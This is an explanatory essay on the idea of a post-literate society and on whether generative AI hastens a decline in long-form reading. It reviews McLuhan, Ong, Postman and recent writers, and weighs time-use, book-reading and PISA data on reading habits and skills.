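# Generative AI and the idea of a post-literate society

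## What is a post-literate society, and how did AI enter the argument?

A post-literate society is one where most people can read but get little of their knowledge, news or entertainment from long texts. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan used the term in 1962, when television was new. It came back into wide use in 2025 and 2026, as surveys in Britain and the United States showed people reading fewer books and as generative AI became an ordinary tool at school and at work. Some writers now argue that AI will complete the shift away from long texts that television and smartphones began. They expect a society split between people who can follow long prose and people who can't, and they doubt that democracy would do well in it.

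### Three conditions under one word

The term "post-literate" is slightly misleading, because basic literacy is not declining. Beatrice Harvey, in the Prindle Institute's *What Does a Post-Literate World Look Like?* (2021), cites an estimate that around 86 percent of the world's people could read in 2016, a share that would have seemed impossible a few centuries ago. It helps to distinguish people who cannot read at all, people who can read but read only short texts such as messages, captions, headlines and posts, and people who read at length. Reading at length here means sustained reading of a continuous text, such as a book or a long article, that the reader has to hold in mind as a whole.

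Post-literacy refers to a condition in which reading mainly short texts becomes normal. In *The End of Reading Is Here*, a long article for The Atlantic, Horowitch (2026) thinks Americans are probably reading more words than ever in emails, texts and comment threads, but objects that these fragments have displaced longer works. She relies on Maryanne Wolf, a neuroscientist at UCLA, who argues that people still decode words well but are losing what specialists call deep reading, in which readers also make inferences, use background knowledge and evaluate the text.

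People who read only short texts may be able to follow a long report but never choose to read one, or they may be unable to follow it past the first few pages. Surveys of leisure habits measure what people choose to read, and reading tests measure what they are able to read, but essays on post-literacy tend to shift between the two without distinguishing them.

The term "post-literate" also implies an earlier time when people mostly read long texts, but such a time is hard to find. In *The Death of Print and the End of Democracy?*, a review in The Common Reader of a book on the subject, Henry Oliver quotes the historian Simon Eliot, who judged that by the middle of the nineteenth century the most common reading was probably the advertising poster, along with tickets, handbills, forms and the newspaper. If a society counts as post-literate whenever most of its reading is short, Victorian Britain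 may qualify. It is more useful to compare how much of what people know and enjoy comes from long texts, then and now, though this is much harder to measure than the number of words they read.

Generative AI, the newest element in the argument, is software that produces text, images or sound on request. The most relevant kind here is the chatbot, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It builds sentences by repeating that prediction, and its developers train it further so that the sentences answer what the user asked. A user can paste in a forty-page report and get a one-paragraph summary, or type one line and get an essay. Unlike television, which gave people something else to do with an evening, a chatbot can do their reading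 and writing for them.

### What print is supposed to do to thought

Three authors who wrote in the age of television gave the usual answer to why the length of a text should matter if people get the information anyway.

In *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), McLuhan argued that printing shifted the balance of human perception from the ear to the eye, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's entry on the book. Speech surrounds a listener, whereas print comes in identical lines, one after another, and McLuhan thought that centuries of print had trained people to think in sequence. He also called typography the first assembly line and the first mass production, in a passage reproduced in Kuhns's *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*. He thought radio and television then undid the training because they deliver many things at once. In another passage that Kuhns collects, McLuhan expected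 the special qualities of print to fade and "oral and auditory values" to revive.

On this account, post-literacy is a pattern of thought, so a person could spend all day reading a feed with no fixed beginning or end and still count as post-literate. McLuhan made very few testable claims about the idea. According to the text in Kuhns, he offered it "all values apart", as a diagnosis rather than a lament.

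Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and historian, made the idea more precise in *Orality and Literacy* (1982). He argued that writing had changed human consciousness more than any other single invention, and that literate people think differently even when they are only talking. He reasoned that writing detaches words from their author, so readers cannot interrupt or get a different answer by asking again. Writing also separates readers from one another. When a speaker asks an audience to look at a handout, they stop being a group and become individual readers. Ong used the term "secondary orality" for the culture of electronic speech and image that arises after writing and still depends on it.

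For evidence he drew on the psychologist Alexander Luria, who travelled to villages in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the 1930s, when peasants there were starting to learn to read. As Horowitch retells it, Luria told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears of Novaya Zemlya were. Peasants who had learned to read drew the conclusion, while the others declined to guess about a place they had never seen. Later scholars attributed some of this difference to other parts of life in a literate society. Luria's work is also hard to apply today because he compared people who could not read with people who had just begun to, and neither group resembles an office worker who reads two hundred messages a day and no books.

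The American critic Neil Postman comes closest to the present question, since he was writing about a country where nearly everyone could read. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), he argued that people practise classifying, inferring and reasoning when they follow a written argument, and that writing "freezes speech" so that they can check it for mistakes. He thought television trained the opposite habit by presenting every subject, including politics, as entertainment. He saw a high point of print culture in the 1850s debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, when ordinary audiences sat through hours of close argument.

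The debates are an awkward example, though, because the audiences were listening. Oliver, in The Common Reader, points out that the nineteenth century had a strong oral culture of its own, with long speeches, and that many people who could not read followed Charles Dickens by hearing his novels read aloud. In *Zombie iPocalypse*, a review for Literary Review, Anthony Gottlieb objects to the related claim that hard abstract thought depends on printed books, noting that Aristotle's pupils in Athens and Aquinas's in thirteenth-century Paris could not easily get books. These cases refute the strong version of the thesis, that sustained reasoning needs a population of print readers. They are compatible with a weaker version, that a fixed text is easier to check than a speech and that people who spend time with such texts get practice at checking. Whether that practice carries over to the rest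 of their thinking is an empirical question, and Postman argued mostly from history.

### Marriott and the smartphone

The current revival owes most to James Marriott, a columnist at The Times of London. Marriott's (2025) online essay *The dawn of the post-literate society*, published in September, brought the ideas of Ong and Postman to more than a million readers, according to The Bookseller's *James Marriott's new book confronts the reality of the reading crisis* (2026). He begins with the "reading revolution" of the eighteenth century, when cheap books and wider schooling spread reading down the social scale. He credits it with a large part in the Enlightenment and the fall of the old monarchies. He then describes a counter-revolution in which smartphones spread through the rich countries in the mid-2010s, reading fell, and scores on reasoning tests began to fall too. Marriott concludes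 that a public without the habits of print will be vulnerable to demagogues, since print is "almost certainly" a precondition of democracy.

He admits in the essay that this history is highly simplified. He was also more tentative in *‘We’re hurtling into a new era’* (2026), an interview with Cherwell, an Oxford student paper. He asked whether modern national democratic politics is possible with a fragmented public, and answered that "we genuinely don't know".

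Marriott's essay mentions AI only once, in brackets, at the end of a list of things students have grown up with. Marriott (2026) expanded the essay into a book, *The New Dark Ages*, in which he counts AI among the threats to literacy but still mainly blames the smartphone. One of his examples of AI content, which The Spectator's review *Will this century see the end of books?* (2026) quotes, is a genre of animated soap opera whose characters have fruit for heads. In this example, AI is another source of video on the phone. Gottlieb finds it odd that Marriott declares the text-based internet to be dying just as AI is filling it with words.

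### How AI came in

Alarm about post-literacy does not depend on AI, and it began well before chatbots were in circulation. In *K-12 Education in a Post-Literate Age*, Doyle (2014), a high-school teacher, declared that American schools had already entered the "Age of Post-Literacy", based on his students' research papers. Writers who do connect AI to post-literacy have done so in several ways.

One concern is the quantity of text AI can produce. Matthew Kirschenbaum, a professor of English, warned in *Prepare for the Textpocalypse* (2023) that plain text is the easiest digital format to automate and that people might stop believing anything they read online. A second concern is reading. In *Reader Bot* (2026), Baron asks what becomes of human reading when software can do it for us. The third is writing, where the boldest forecast came from a programmer and investor.

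In *Writes and Write-Nots*, Graham (2024) predicted that in a couple of decades few people will be able to write. He argues that writing is hard because it requires clear thought, but good jobs demand it. For most of history the only alternatives were paying someone else or plagiarizing, so nearly everyone whose job involved writing had to learn to do it passably. Graham thinks AI removes that pressure, so people who like writing will keep doing it well and the merely competent will stop. He expects the same split among thinkers, because he holds that some kinds of thinking can only be done in writing. He compares this to physical strength, which most people once got from their work and now only those who choose to exercise have.

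Graham's short essay offers no data. His argument depends most on the claim that the middle group of writers will disappear. This assumes that pressure from school and work was what kept moderate writers writing, and that nothing (exams, say, or employers who want to see a person think) will replace it. His deadline is also too far off for anyone to have checked his prediction yet.

In *Why Reading Matters*, Newport presents Horowitch's July 2026 article as an elaboration of concerns that Marriott had raised, which is fair for most of the article. Like Marriott, she blames television, then the phone. Late in the piece, she calls generative AI the first tool to threaten "the continued existence of writing". She must mean the act of composing, because she complains a few paragraphs later that AI is producing far too much text. She argues that people find out what they think by writing it down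 and that the effort exposes weak reasoning, so a tool that removes the effort also removes the learning. That would be cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool. Unlike Graham, she also argues that readers need more judgment of their own as persuasive machine prose, some of it wrong, becomes more common, and she thinks they lose that judgment when the machine writes for them.

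Neither Graham nor Horowitch shows whether people who stopped writing would read less, or less deeply. They might keep reading novels, much as most people who listen to music cannot play it. The literary scholar Dolven (2026) imagines roughly this in *The End of the Sentence*, describing a public that still reads, but no longer as people who write sentences themselves.

### The record of earlier alarms

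Anyone who has met essays like these before will suspect that every generation produces them. The suspicion has a good deal behind it.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates objects to writing. Ong counts four complaints: writing puts outside the mind what belongs inside it, weakens memory, cannot answer a question, and cannot defend itself. Ong noticed that people in his own day made much the same complaints about computers. The complaint about memory applies to chatbots almost unchanged, but the last two do not, because a chatbot will answer questions and defend any text it is given.

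In the eighteenth century, critics worried about novels. Thomas Jefferson thought a passion for them was one of the great obstacles to educating women, because it spoiled them for "wholesome reading", and Marriott quotes a German clergyman who compared keen readers to addicts. Aeon's *What we think is a decline in literacy is a design problem* cites a 1796 journal that called the taste for novels a universal depravity among women. Critics later worried about newspapers. In 1900 Arthur Reed Kimball complained in The Atlantic, which also published Horowitch's article, that the daily paper was crowding out books, and that even people who claimed to read it for the news from Washington turned first to a bicycle adventure or the capture of a burglar. Horowitch cites both Kimball and Jefferson, and concedes that her own article may one day look like theirs.

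This record shows that people raise the alarm whether or not harm follows, so today's alarm is weak evidence of anything. It does not show that the earlier alarms were all false. Socrates was probably right about memory. Horowitch agrees, and cites the media theorist Andrey Mir's observation that society gained in shared records what individuals lost. Marriott thinks the conservatives who feared mass reading were also right, since it helped to destroy the social order they loved. In both cases something was lost, even though later generations preferred the result. People often joke that Plato *wrote down* the case against writing, but as Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble* points out, the joke doesn't answer his argument.

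The older alarms also differ from today's because Jefferson and the clergyman were upset that people read too much, and the novels they objected to are long-form reading. Kimball is a closer match, because he feared that short pieces would drive out long ones. But in 1964 Time magazine, with a circulation above three million, could still put the fiction writer John Cheever on its cover, which counts against his prediction. Horowitch says that the television critics McLuhan and Postman were not wrong, only early. She may be right, but the same can be said of any failed forecast unless its author says in advance what would count against it. Martin Puchner, a Harvard scholar of the history of writing who long advised people to resist doomsday scenarios, told her that he now believes this one. His change of mind deserves some weight, though it is a judgment about where things are heading and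 not a finding.

### Four claims to test

History will not settle the matter, then, and the argument is too big to test in one piece. It comes apart into four claims:

1. Long-form reading is declining. This is a claim about habits, and about the skills that go with them, and it could be true in one country and false in the next.
2. Generative AI speeds the decline, whether by flooding people with text, by summarising what they would have read or by writing what they would have written.
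3. The decline divides people into classes. Sociologists already speak of a reading class, a minority that reads books habitually and is marked off by education and status, and the essayist Mary Harrington has put the worry in terms of class.
4. The classes stop understanding each other, and democracy suffers. For this to happen they would have to become communicative classes, groups whose members follow public affairs through the same forms of communication, such as long prose or short video.

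Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next. Marriott could be right about the decline in reading even if AI had nothing to do with it, since the decline he describes began years before ChatGPT. If everyone's reading fell by the same amount, the decline would create no new classes. Graham's split is between people who write and people who don't, so it could develop even if reading held steady. Two groups with very different reading habits may still watch the same debates, share workplaces and understand each other well enough to vote in the same elections.

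Another problem with the claim about democracy is that nobody has said how much long reading a democracy needs. Gottlieb raises this question, and also asks who must do the reading and what kind it must be. Oliver similarly argues in The Common Reader that the scholars whose letters and books helped to make the Scientific Revolution were a small elite, and that liberal institutions may get by with a minority of serious readers. Marriott would reply that mass reading ended the monopoly such a minority once had on knowledge.

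## Are people reading fewer long texts?

People are probably reading fewer long texts, at least in the United States and Britain, although none of the main surveys measures long-form reading directly. Researchers have asked people what they did yesterday, how many books they read last year or whether they enjoy reading, and the answers show different trends. Far fewer Americans read for pleasure on an average day than twenty years ago. The share who read at least part of a book in a year has held roughly steady in one long-running survey and slipped in another.

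### Reading on an average day

The most quoted figures come from the American Time Use Survey, a federal survey that asks people aged 15 and over to recall everything they did the day before. In *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years*, Bone, Bu and colleagues (2025) analysed 236,270 responses from 2003 to 2023, leaving out 2020 because the pandemic had interrupted the interviews. They counted people as reading for pleasure if they spent at least a minute on a book, magazine, newspaper, e-reader or audiobook for their own interest. The share of people who read for pleasure on a given day fell from 28 percent in 2004 to 16 percent in 2023.

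The researchers put the fall at 3 percent a year, measured against the previous year's figure. At that rate, 28 percent in 2004 becomes about 16 percent after nineteen years (28 × 0.97¹⁹ = 15.7). Starting in 2004 slightly exaggerates the trend, because that year was the peak. Axios' *Reading for pleasure is going out of style* (2025) gives the 2003 figure as 26 percent, and a fall from 26 to 16 percent over twenty years is about 2.4 percent a year. The researchers' own estimate uses data from every year, so it doesn't depend on the choice of a starting point.

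The average time people spend reading for pleasure has fallen less sharply than the share of people who read. Between 2004 and 2023, that share fell by 43 percent, while the average time across the whole population fell from 23 minutes a day to 16, or about 30 percent. The 2023 average includes the 84 percent who did not read at all, so dividing 16 minutes by 0.16 gives about 100 minutes for each person who did. This is close to the 97 minutes that Bone and colleagues report from the unrounded data. Readers in 2003 averaged 83 minutes. The people who still read have not necessarily become keener. If those who used to glance at a magazine for ten minutes stop, the average among the remaining readers rises even though nobody reads for longer.

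Changes in the survey's categories may account for some of the early fall. Until 2006 the survey counted reading the Bible and other scripture as reading for personal interest, but it has since counted it as religious practice. Bone and colleagues expect the effect to be very small, and reading time kept falling afterwards. Iyengar reports in *Federal Data on Reading for Pleasure*, an article for the US National Endowment for the Arts, that Americans read for more than 19 minutes a day in each year from 2013 to 2015, about 17 minutes in 2016, and 15 or 16 minutes from 2017 to 2023.

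Reading time has hardly changed since 2017. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, the official table for 2025, shows that 16.1 percent of people read on a given day. The average across everyone was again 16 minutes, compared with 2.6 hours of television. Most of the fall in minutes had therefore happened by 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

### Reading over a year

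Surveys that ask about a whole year show less change. In October 2025 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked 8,046 American adults how many books they had read "either all or part of the way through" in the past 12 months, counting e-books and audiobooks. Three-quarters had read at least one. Bishop (2026), in *Americans still opt for print books over digital or audio versions*, describes that share as fairly stable since 2011, when it was 78 percent. The formats changed more, with the share who had read a printed book falling from 72 to 64 percent and the share who had listened to an audiobook rising from 11 to 26 percent.

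Pew's surveys don't show a clear decline in the share of adults who had read more than ten books. That share was 31 percent in late 2011 and 24 percent in 2025, but the full results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 181* (2026) show that it was already 24 percent in early 2012, about two months after the first survey. It has varied between 24 and 29 percent since. Reading habits can't have changed that much in two months, so the 2011 figure is a poor starting point for a trend.

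The National Endowment for the Arts has found a clearer decline. Its *Arts Participation Patterns in 2022* (2023) uses an arts survey that the Census Bureau has run roughly every five years since 1982. The bureau asked 6,578 adults about their reading, and only 48.5 percent had read a book in the previous year other than for work or school. The figure was 54.6 percent in 2012, according to Iyengar, and 61 percent in 1992, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Book Reading Behavior*. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of adults who read a novel or short story fell more than the share who read any book, from 45.2 percent to 37.6 percent.

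The American pattern may not hold in other countries. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences compared book reading among people aged 25 to 64 and found that the American rate was close to those of Slovakia and Latvia, and far below those of Switzerland, Finland, Norway and four other countries where more than 70 percent read books. In Australia, 69 percent of people aged 15 and over read or listened to a book for pleasure in 2022, down from 72 percent in 2019, according to Books+Publishing's *Arts participation survey 2022* (2023).

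Commercial polls can differ widely on how much people read in a year, so any single figure is unreliable. *Most Americans didn't read many books in 2025*, by the polling firm YouGov, reports a December 2025 survey of 2,203 adult citizens from its opt-in panel. It found that 40 percent had read no books that year, with a median of two books and a mean of eight. Verasight's *Most Americans read a few books or none at all last year*, based on a poll of 1,000 adults in the same month, found that only 25 percent had read none. The share who had read ten or more books was similar, at 19 percent in one poll and 21 percent in the other, but the share who had read one to four was 27 percent in YouGov's poll and 38 percent in Verasight's.

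Question wording may explain part of the gap, because YouGov has also produced the lower figure. In its June 2026 poll for CBS News, reported in *A third of Americans say they're reading fewer books*, only a quarter of adults said they don't generally read books. Someone who read one book on holiday two years ago could truthfully give either answer. A third of respondents also thought they read fewer books for enjoyment than ten years earlier, but this relies on their memory of a decade ago, and the net change depends on how many others now read more.

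### Why the series disagree

| Series | What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-use diaries (Bone and colleagues; Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Read for pleasure on a given day | 28% (2004) | 16% (2025) |
| Pew Research Center | Read all or part of a book in 12 months | 78% (2011) | 75% (2025) |
| National Endowment for the Arts | Read a book in 12 months, outside work and school | 54.6% (2012) | 48.5% (2022) |
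| YouGov | Read at least one book in the year | Similar (2023) | 59% (2025) |

The largest gap in the table is between the daily and yearly measures. Bone and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates, but the daily rate can fall steeply without the yearly rate falling. Suppose 75 percent of people read at some point each year. If 28 percent read on a given day, the average reader reads on 28/75 of days, or about 136 days a year. If only 16 percent do, the average falls to about 78 days. A yearly survey would not show this drop, because the same 75 percent would still read at some point in the year. These numbers are only illustrative, since Pew asked about books and the diaries also cover magazines and newspapers.

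McGill Office for Science and Society's *The 'Reading Crisis' in Perspective* reports that in Gallup polls, the average number of books American adults said they had read in a year fell from 15.6 in 2016 to 12.6 in 2022. Gallup's analyst attributed the drop to avid readers reading fewer books, not to more people giving up books altogether. This matters more to the argument about long texts than the number of non-readers does, because a person who goes from twenty books a year to eight reads far fewer long texts but still counts as a reader in yearly surveys.

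The surveys also differ in which books they count. Pew counts books that people only partly read, as well as books assigned to students, which the National Endowment for the Arts excludes. Both differences raise Pew's figure. In the arts survey, other people answered on behalf of about 23 percent of the full sample, and they may not have known about every book the person had read.

Audiobooks make little difference to the yearly figures. In YouGov's poll, 23 percent of people had listened to one, but only 2 percent had listened to audiobooks and read nothing else. Audiobooks matter more in the diaries, which record only a person's main activity at a time (except for childcare). Someone who listens to a novel on the drive to work is recorded as driving. The share of adults who use audiobooks has more than doubled since 2011, so the diaries probably miss more of this listening than they used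 to. It is debatable whether listening should count as long-form reading, but someone who listens to a whole novel has at least followed a long continuous text.

A change of method complicates Pew's trend too. Pew interviewed people by telephone until 2021, but most people answered online in 2025. People are more likely to overstate respectable habits, such as reading, to a live interviewer, so the switch should have lowered the figure, but it was 75 percent both times. Either slightly more people are reading, or people who join survey panels read more than those who answer the phone, and the results don't show which.

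Some critics distrust the diaries for a similar reason. *It's the end of reading as we know it!* (Ingram, 2026), a newsletter essay replying to The Atlantic, objects that the time-use survey relies on people agreeing to talk to a stranger and then telling the truth. The first worry is fair, as the survey's response rate fell from 57.8 to 35.8 percent over the period. The second is less serious, because if people always overstate their reading by the same amount, the level is wrong but the trend is still accurate. Misreporting would create a false decline only if Americans had become more honest about not reading. That could happen if reading lost prestige, but nobody has shown that it did.

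### Children and teenagers

The National Literacy Trust, a charity that surveys children through their schools, has the longest British series on children's reading. Its *Our latest research shows modest rise in children's reading engagement* (2026) reports that 36.1 percent of those aged 8 to 18 enjoyed reading in their free time, up from 32.7 percent in 2025. This counts children who answered "very much" or "quite a lot", according to Teacher magazine's *Young people's enjoyment of reading increasing*. The share who read daily in their free time rose from 18.7 to 20.3 percent.

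The 2026 rise in enjoyment was small, and the first in five years. In 2016, 58.6 percent enjoyed reading and 32.0 percent read daily, according to the National Literacy Trust's *Reading for Pleasure*. The 2026 rise reversed about an eighth of the fall in enjoyment since then. But 2016 was a good year, and the fall looks smaller when measured from 2005, when about one in two young people were keen readers, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society.

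Educate Magazine's *Children's reading enjoyment plummets to worst level in almost two decades* reported that, in a survey of more than 76,000 children, the share who enjoyed reading fell from 43.4 percent in 2023 to 34.6 percent in 2024, about a third of the total fall since 2016. Tastes seldom change so fast, and part of the drop may reflect which children took part, because reading habits vary greatly with age. *Trajectories of leisure reading for children with literacy difficulties*, which draws on a study that followed the same British children as they grew up, reports that 46.9 percent read for pleasure most days at age 11, 22.1 percent at 14 and 13.4 percent at 17. A survey that reached more teenagers than the year before would show less reading even if no child's habits had changed, unless its analysts adjusted for age.

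American children also read for fun less often than they used to. In the National Center for Education Statistics' *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026), 37 percent of nine-year-olds read for fun almost every day, compared with 53 percent in 1984. Among thirteen-year-olds, the share fell from 35 to 14 percent. According to Iyengar, the share of nine-year-olds was still 53 percent in 2012, so their whole decline came after that, while the share of thirteen-year-olds had already fallen to 27 percent. Neither share has changed significantly since the previous tests, in 2022 for nine-year-olds and 2023 for thirteen-year-olds.

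These questions cover enjoyment and frequency, but not the length of the texts. The National Literacy Trust asks about reading of all kinds, including song lyrics, which 60.7 percent of children read on screens in 2025. About half (49.3 percent) read fiction in print at least once a month. A teenager who looks up lyrics every night could count as a daily reader, while one who finishes a long novel every school holiday would not.

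### Online reading and newsletters

Critics of the decline story often reply that reading has moved online. Ingram quotes Anne Helen Petersen, who writes a newsletter called *Culture Study* and who tried to work out how much she had read for pleasure the day before. She had spent 30 minutes on a book before bed. She had also spent 45 minutes on captions posted by dahlia accounts, newsletters in the Substack app and interviews with a podcast guest. A time-use diary would probably record the book and miss the rest. Bone and colleagues accept that their measure is unlikely to include blogs or online news. (Ingram goes too far in adding that it left out e-books, since e-readers have been among the survey's listed examples since 2011.)

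Petersen's 45 minutes include both long texts and very short ones, which is a general problem in measuring online reading. The diaries would show a loss for someone who replaced a printed magazine with a few long newsletters, even though that person gave up no long-form reading, while someone who replaced it with captions gave up nearly all of it. The growth of newsletters is a good reason to think the diaries overstate the decline, but subscriber numbers can't show by how much, because people subscribe to many newsletters they never open.

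The diaries allow a rough check of whether online reading has made up for the decline. Average reading time fell by 7 minutes a day between 2004 and 2023. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics table for 2025, Americans spent about 13 minutes a day using a computer for leisure, not counting games. If online reading belongs in that category, it could make up the loss only if more than half of that time went to long reading that people did not do in 2004. That seems unlikely, given everything else people do on computers for fun. People may well forget to report what they read on their phones in odd moments, but such reading is rarely long.

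Canadian diaries offer a better test because they included online reading. According to *Sedentary behaviour surveillance in Canada*, leisure reading among people under 50 stayed about level or fell only slightly between 1986 and 2015. It fell by about 18 minutes a day among those aged 50 to 64 and by 12 minutes among those 65 and over. Counting online text therefore removes most of the decline among younger adults but leaves a large one among older people. However, younger Canadians had little reading time to lose, since those under 50 were reading for only 6 to 12 minutes a day by 2015. The data also end that year, so they miss the last decade of smartphone use.

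Even the reading that surveys do cover may be short. The American diaries count a minute with a newspaper as reading, and Pew counts a few pages of a book. The closest thing to a measure of length is the total time diary readers spent reading in a day, which in 2023 averaged 97 minutes, with a median of 60. An hour is long enough for several chapters or a long article, but it could equally be made up of six ten-minute spells.

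### Book sales and old bestsellers

Bookselling looks healthier than one would expect from any of these series. Ingram reports that American book sales are near record highs and above their level of a decade ago, and that the number of independent bookshops has grown by 70 percent since 2020. This would be hard to explain if people were abandoning long texts altogether.

Sales and reading are only loosely connected, though. Book sales jumped during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, and publishers hoped that new readers were part of the reason, according to Publishers Weekly's *NEA Finds Worrying Drop in Reading Participation* (2023). But in the arts survey, the share of adults who read books fell by about four percentage points between 2017 and 2022. Bone and colleagues had also expected reading to rise between 2019 and 2021, but found no increase in the share of people who read on a given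 day. Existing readers may have bought more books, or people may have bought books they did not read. A few heavy buyers can also keep sales growing while the number of readers shrinks.

Writers also disagree about what people used to read. In her Atlantic article, Horowitch noted that America's best-selling novel in 1958 was the English translation of Boris Pasternak's *Doctor Zhivago*, and that sentences in New York Times bestsellers are now about a third shorter than they were a century ago. Ingram and other critics reply that the *Doctor Zhivago* example is misleading. The Soviet Union had banned the novel, copies had been smuggled to Milan, and Pasternak won the Nobel Prize that year, so many people probably bought it because it was famous. Other bestsellers of 1958 included *Anatomy of a Murder*, a courtroom drama, and *Please Don't Eat the Daisies*, a book of humorous essays about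 parenting.

The critics are right that a single title is very weak evidence of what a country reads, since anyone can make a period look serious or silly by choosing the right book. Comparing sentence length doesn't solve this problem, because a very long novel can have short sentences. But Ingram's suggestion that many copies of *Doctor Zhivago* sat unread is a guess, and it undermines the essay's appeal to current sales, because if buyers in 1958 left famous books unread, buyers today may be doing the same.

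Apart from the bestsellers, there is little evidence about reading in the middle of the twentieth century. The McGill Office for Science and Society doubts that there was ever a long golden age, since the mass printing of books and magazines took off only after the Second World War, at about the same time as television. But Bone and colleagues cite research that suggests reading for pleasure declined from the 1940s onwards. Comparisons are more reliable from the 1970s. According to McGill, 40 percent of American adults in 1978 said they had read 11 or more books in the past year, compared with 28 percent in 2022. Bone and colleagues also cite survey data showing that the share of Americans aged 17 and 18 who read a book or magazine every day fell from 60 percent in the late 1970s to 16 percent by 2016.

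## Are the skills that long texts demand getting weaker?

Teenagers' reading scores have fallen in most rich countries over the past decade, and questions about longer texts account for much of the fall. Adults' scores have stagnated or dropped in nearly every country with comparable results. It is harder to tell whether people have lost the ability to follow a long text or just try less hard, because either could lead a student to give the same answer.

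### How a reader follows a long text

A reader starts by recognising words. Practised readers do this so fast that it takes almost no attention, while a beginner who has to sound out each word may forget how a sentence began before reaching the end. Avvisati explains in *What can we learn from the PISA reading-fluency test?* that fluent readers can spend their effort on understanding rather than on recognising words. The OECD found that, in every major language group, 15-year-olds below the basic level in reading needed more time to read and understand even short sentences.

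Readers also need to know what the words mean and something about the subject. In a 1988 experiment, Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie gave 64 American pupils aged about 12 to 14 a description of half an inning of baseball, then asked them to act it out with small figures and summarise it. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball did better than good readers who knew little. A person's comprehension therefore varies from one text to another with their knowledge of the subject, and a reading test always partly measures what people already know.

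Writers leave a great deal out, so readers have to infer it. If a writer describes Anna taking an umbrella to work and arriving with a bundle of bent wires, most readers will conclude that it was windy and probably wet.

Readers build a mental picture of the people, events or claims that a text describes, which the psychologist Walter Kintsch called a situation model. They add each new sentence to the model and revise it when something doesn't fit. Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien showed this in 1993 with a story about a woman called Mary. Some readers saw a version that described her as a strict vegetarian. When she ordered a cheeseburger several sentences later, those readers slowed down, even though the sentence made sense by itself and followed naturally from the one before. They still had the earlier description in mind.

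Length matters most at this last stage. Reading a caption requires word recognition, knowledge and often some inference, but leaves the reader very little to revise. In a long report, a finding on page thirty may undermine an assumption on page two, and a reader who has forgotten the assumption won't notice.

### Wolf's account of deep reading

Maryanne Wolf, the neuroscientist whose work Horowitch relied on in The Atlantic, described deep reading in *Proust and the Squid* (2007) and *Reader, Come Home* (2018). Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved a part for reading, so each child has to build a reading circuit by linking areas that already handle vision, speech and meaning. With practice, the circuit also takes in slower processes, such as drawing analogies, imagining another person's point of view and judging whether an argument is sound. Wolf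 argues that people who mostly skim use these processes less and come to skim by default, even when a book is difficult.

There is good evidence that learning to read changes the brain. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published brain scans of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. The better people read, the more strongly one visual area responded to written words, and this was also true of the late learners.

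The claim that skimming weakens deep reading has much less evidence behind it. Pablo Delgado and colleagues combined 54 studies in 2018 and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper than on a screen, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. But those studies compared paper and screens within a single sitting, so they can't show what years of skimming do. Lidia Altamura and colleagues came closer in a 2023 review of people's reading habits. They found almost no overall relation between reading on screens for leisure and comprehension, though it was slightly negative for younger pupils and slightly positive for older students. Neither review followed adults over several years to see whether skimmers get worse at deep reading.

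Wolf gives an example from her own life. She went back to Hermann Hesse's *The Glass Bead Game*, a novel she had once loved, and couldn't bear to read it. She then set herself short daily reading sessions, and after about two weeks her old way of reading returned. This is one person's experience, but such a quick recovery suggests a lapsed habit more than a decayed brain circuit.

### The 2025 test of 15-year-olds

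The largest body of evidence on reading skill comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds every few years. About 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the latest test in 2025, and the OECD published the results in September 2026.

Reading scores across the OECD fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD equates to about a year and a half of learning. *PISA 2025*, a commentary on the results by the OECD's education director (Schleicher, 2026), reports an average of 463 for the 35 member countries with comparable scores over time. That was 14 points lower than in 2022 and 25 lower than in 2018. So half of the decline since 2015 happened before ChatGPT existed. The other half happened while ChatGPT was spreading, but students' lives also changed in other ways in those years.

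PISA points convert only roughly into years of learning. The usual rate is 20 points a year, but the estimates for reading in the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* range from about 11 points in Serbia to 34 in Scotland, and the OECD advises against using a single rate for every country. The 14 points that American students lost after 2022 equal about eight months of learning at the usual rate, but more than a year at the 12 points estimated for the United States.

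Of the 74 education systems with comparable results, 42 did worse in reading in 2025 than in 2022. Latvia lost 45 points, while Türkiye gained 16 and the United Kingdom's score did not change. American scores fell by 14 points, the same as the OECD average, as Sawchuk (2026) notes in *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*, but they are still among the highest in the world. Over the whole decade, the OECD's trend lines for Britain and the United States fall by about 7 points each, roughly a quarter of the average decline. Most of the recent essays on post-literacy come from these two countries, and their modest losses fit the argument rather poorly. By the same measure, the Netherlands, Norway and Finland have all lost more than 50 points.

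Between 2018 and 2022, students' success rates fell most on questions that asked them to evaluate a text or combine several pieces of information, sometimes from different sources. They fell least on questions that asked for a single fact, which students can often find by scanning. One would expect this pattern if deep reading were declining and basic reading were not. But the OECD found that losses over the full period from 2018 to 2025 were more even across types of question. Text length still made a large difference, and success rates fell fastest on questions with longer texts.

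PISA texts are short, since students have only an hour for the whole reading test, so the results can't directly show how well students would read a book. But if students have more trouble with a page or two than they did in 2018, they are unlikely to have become better at reading three hundred pages.

### Hasty reading and low effort

Instances of what the OECD calls hasty reading nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9 percent, according to its summary of *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. A computer times every answer, and an answer counts as hasty if it is wrong and came much faster than expected.

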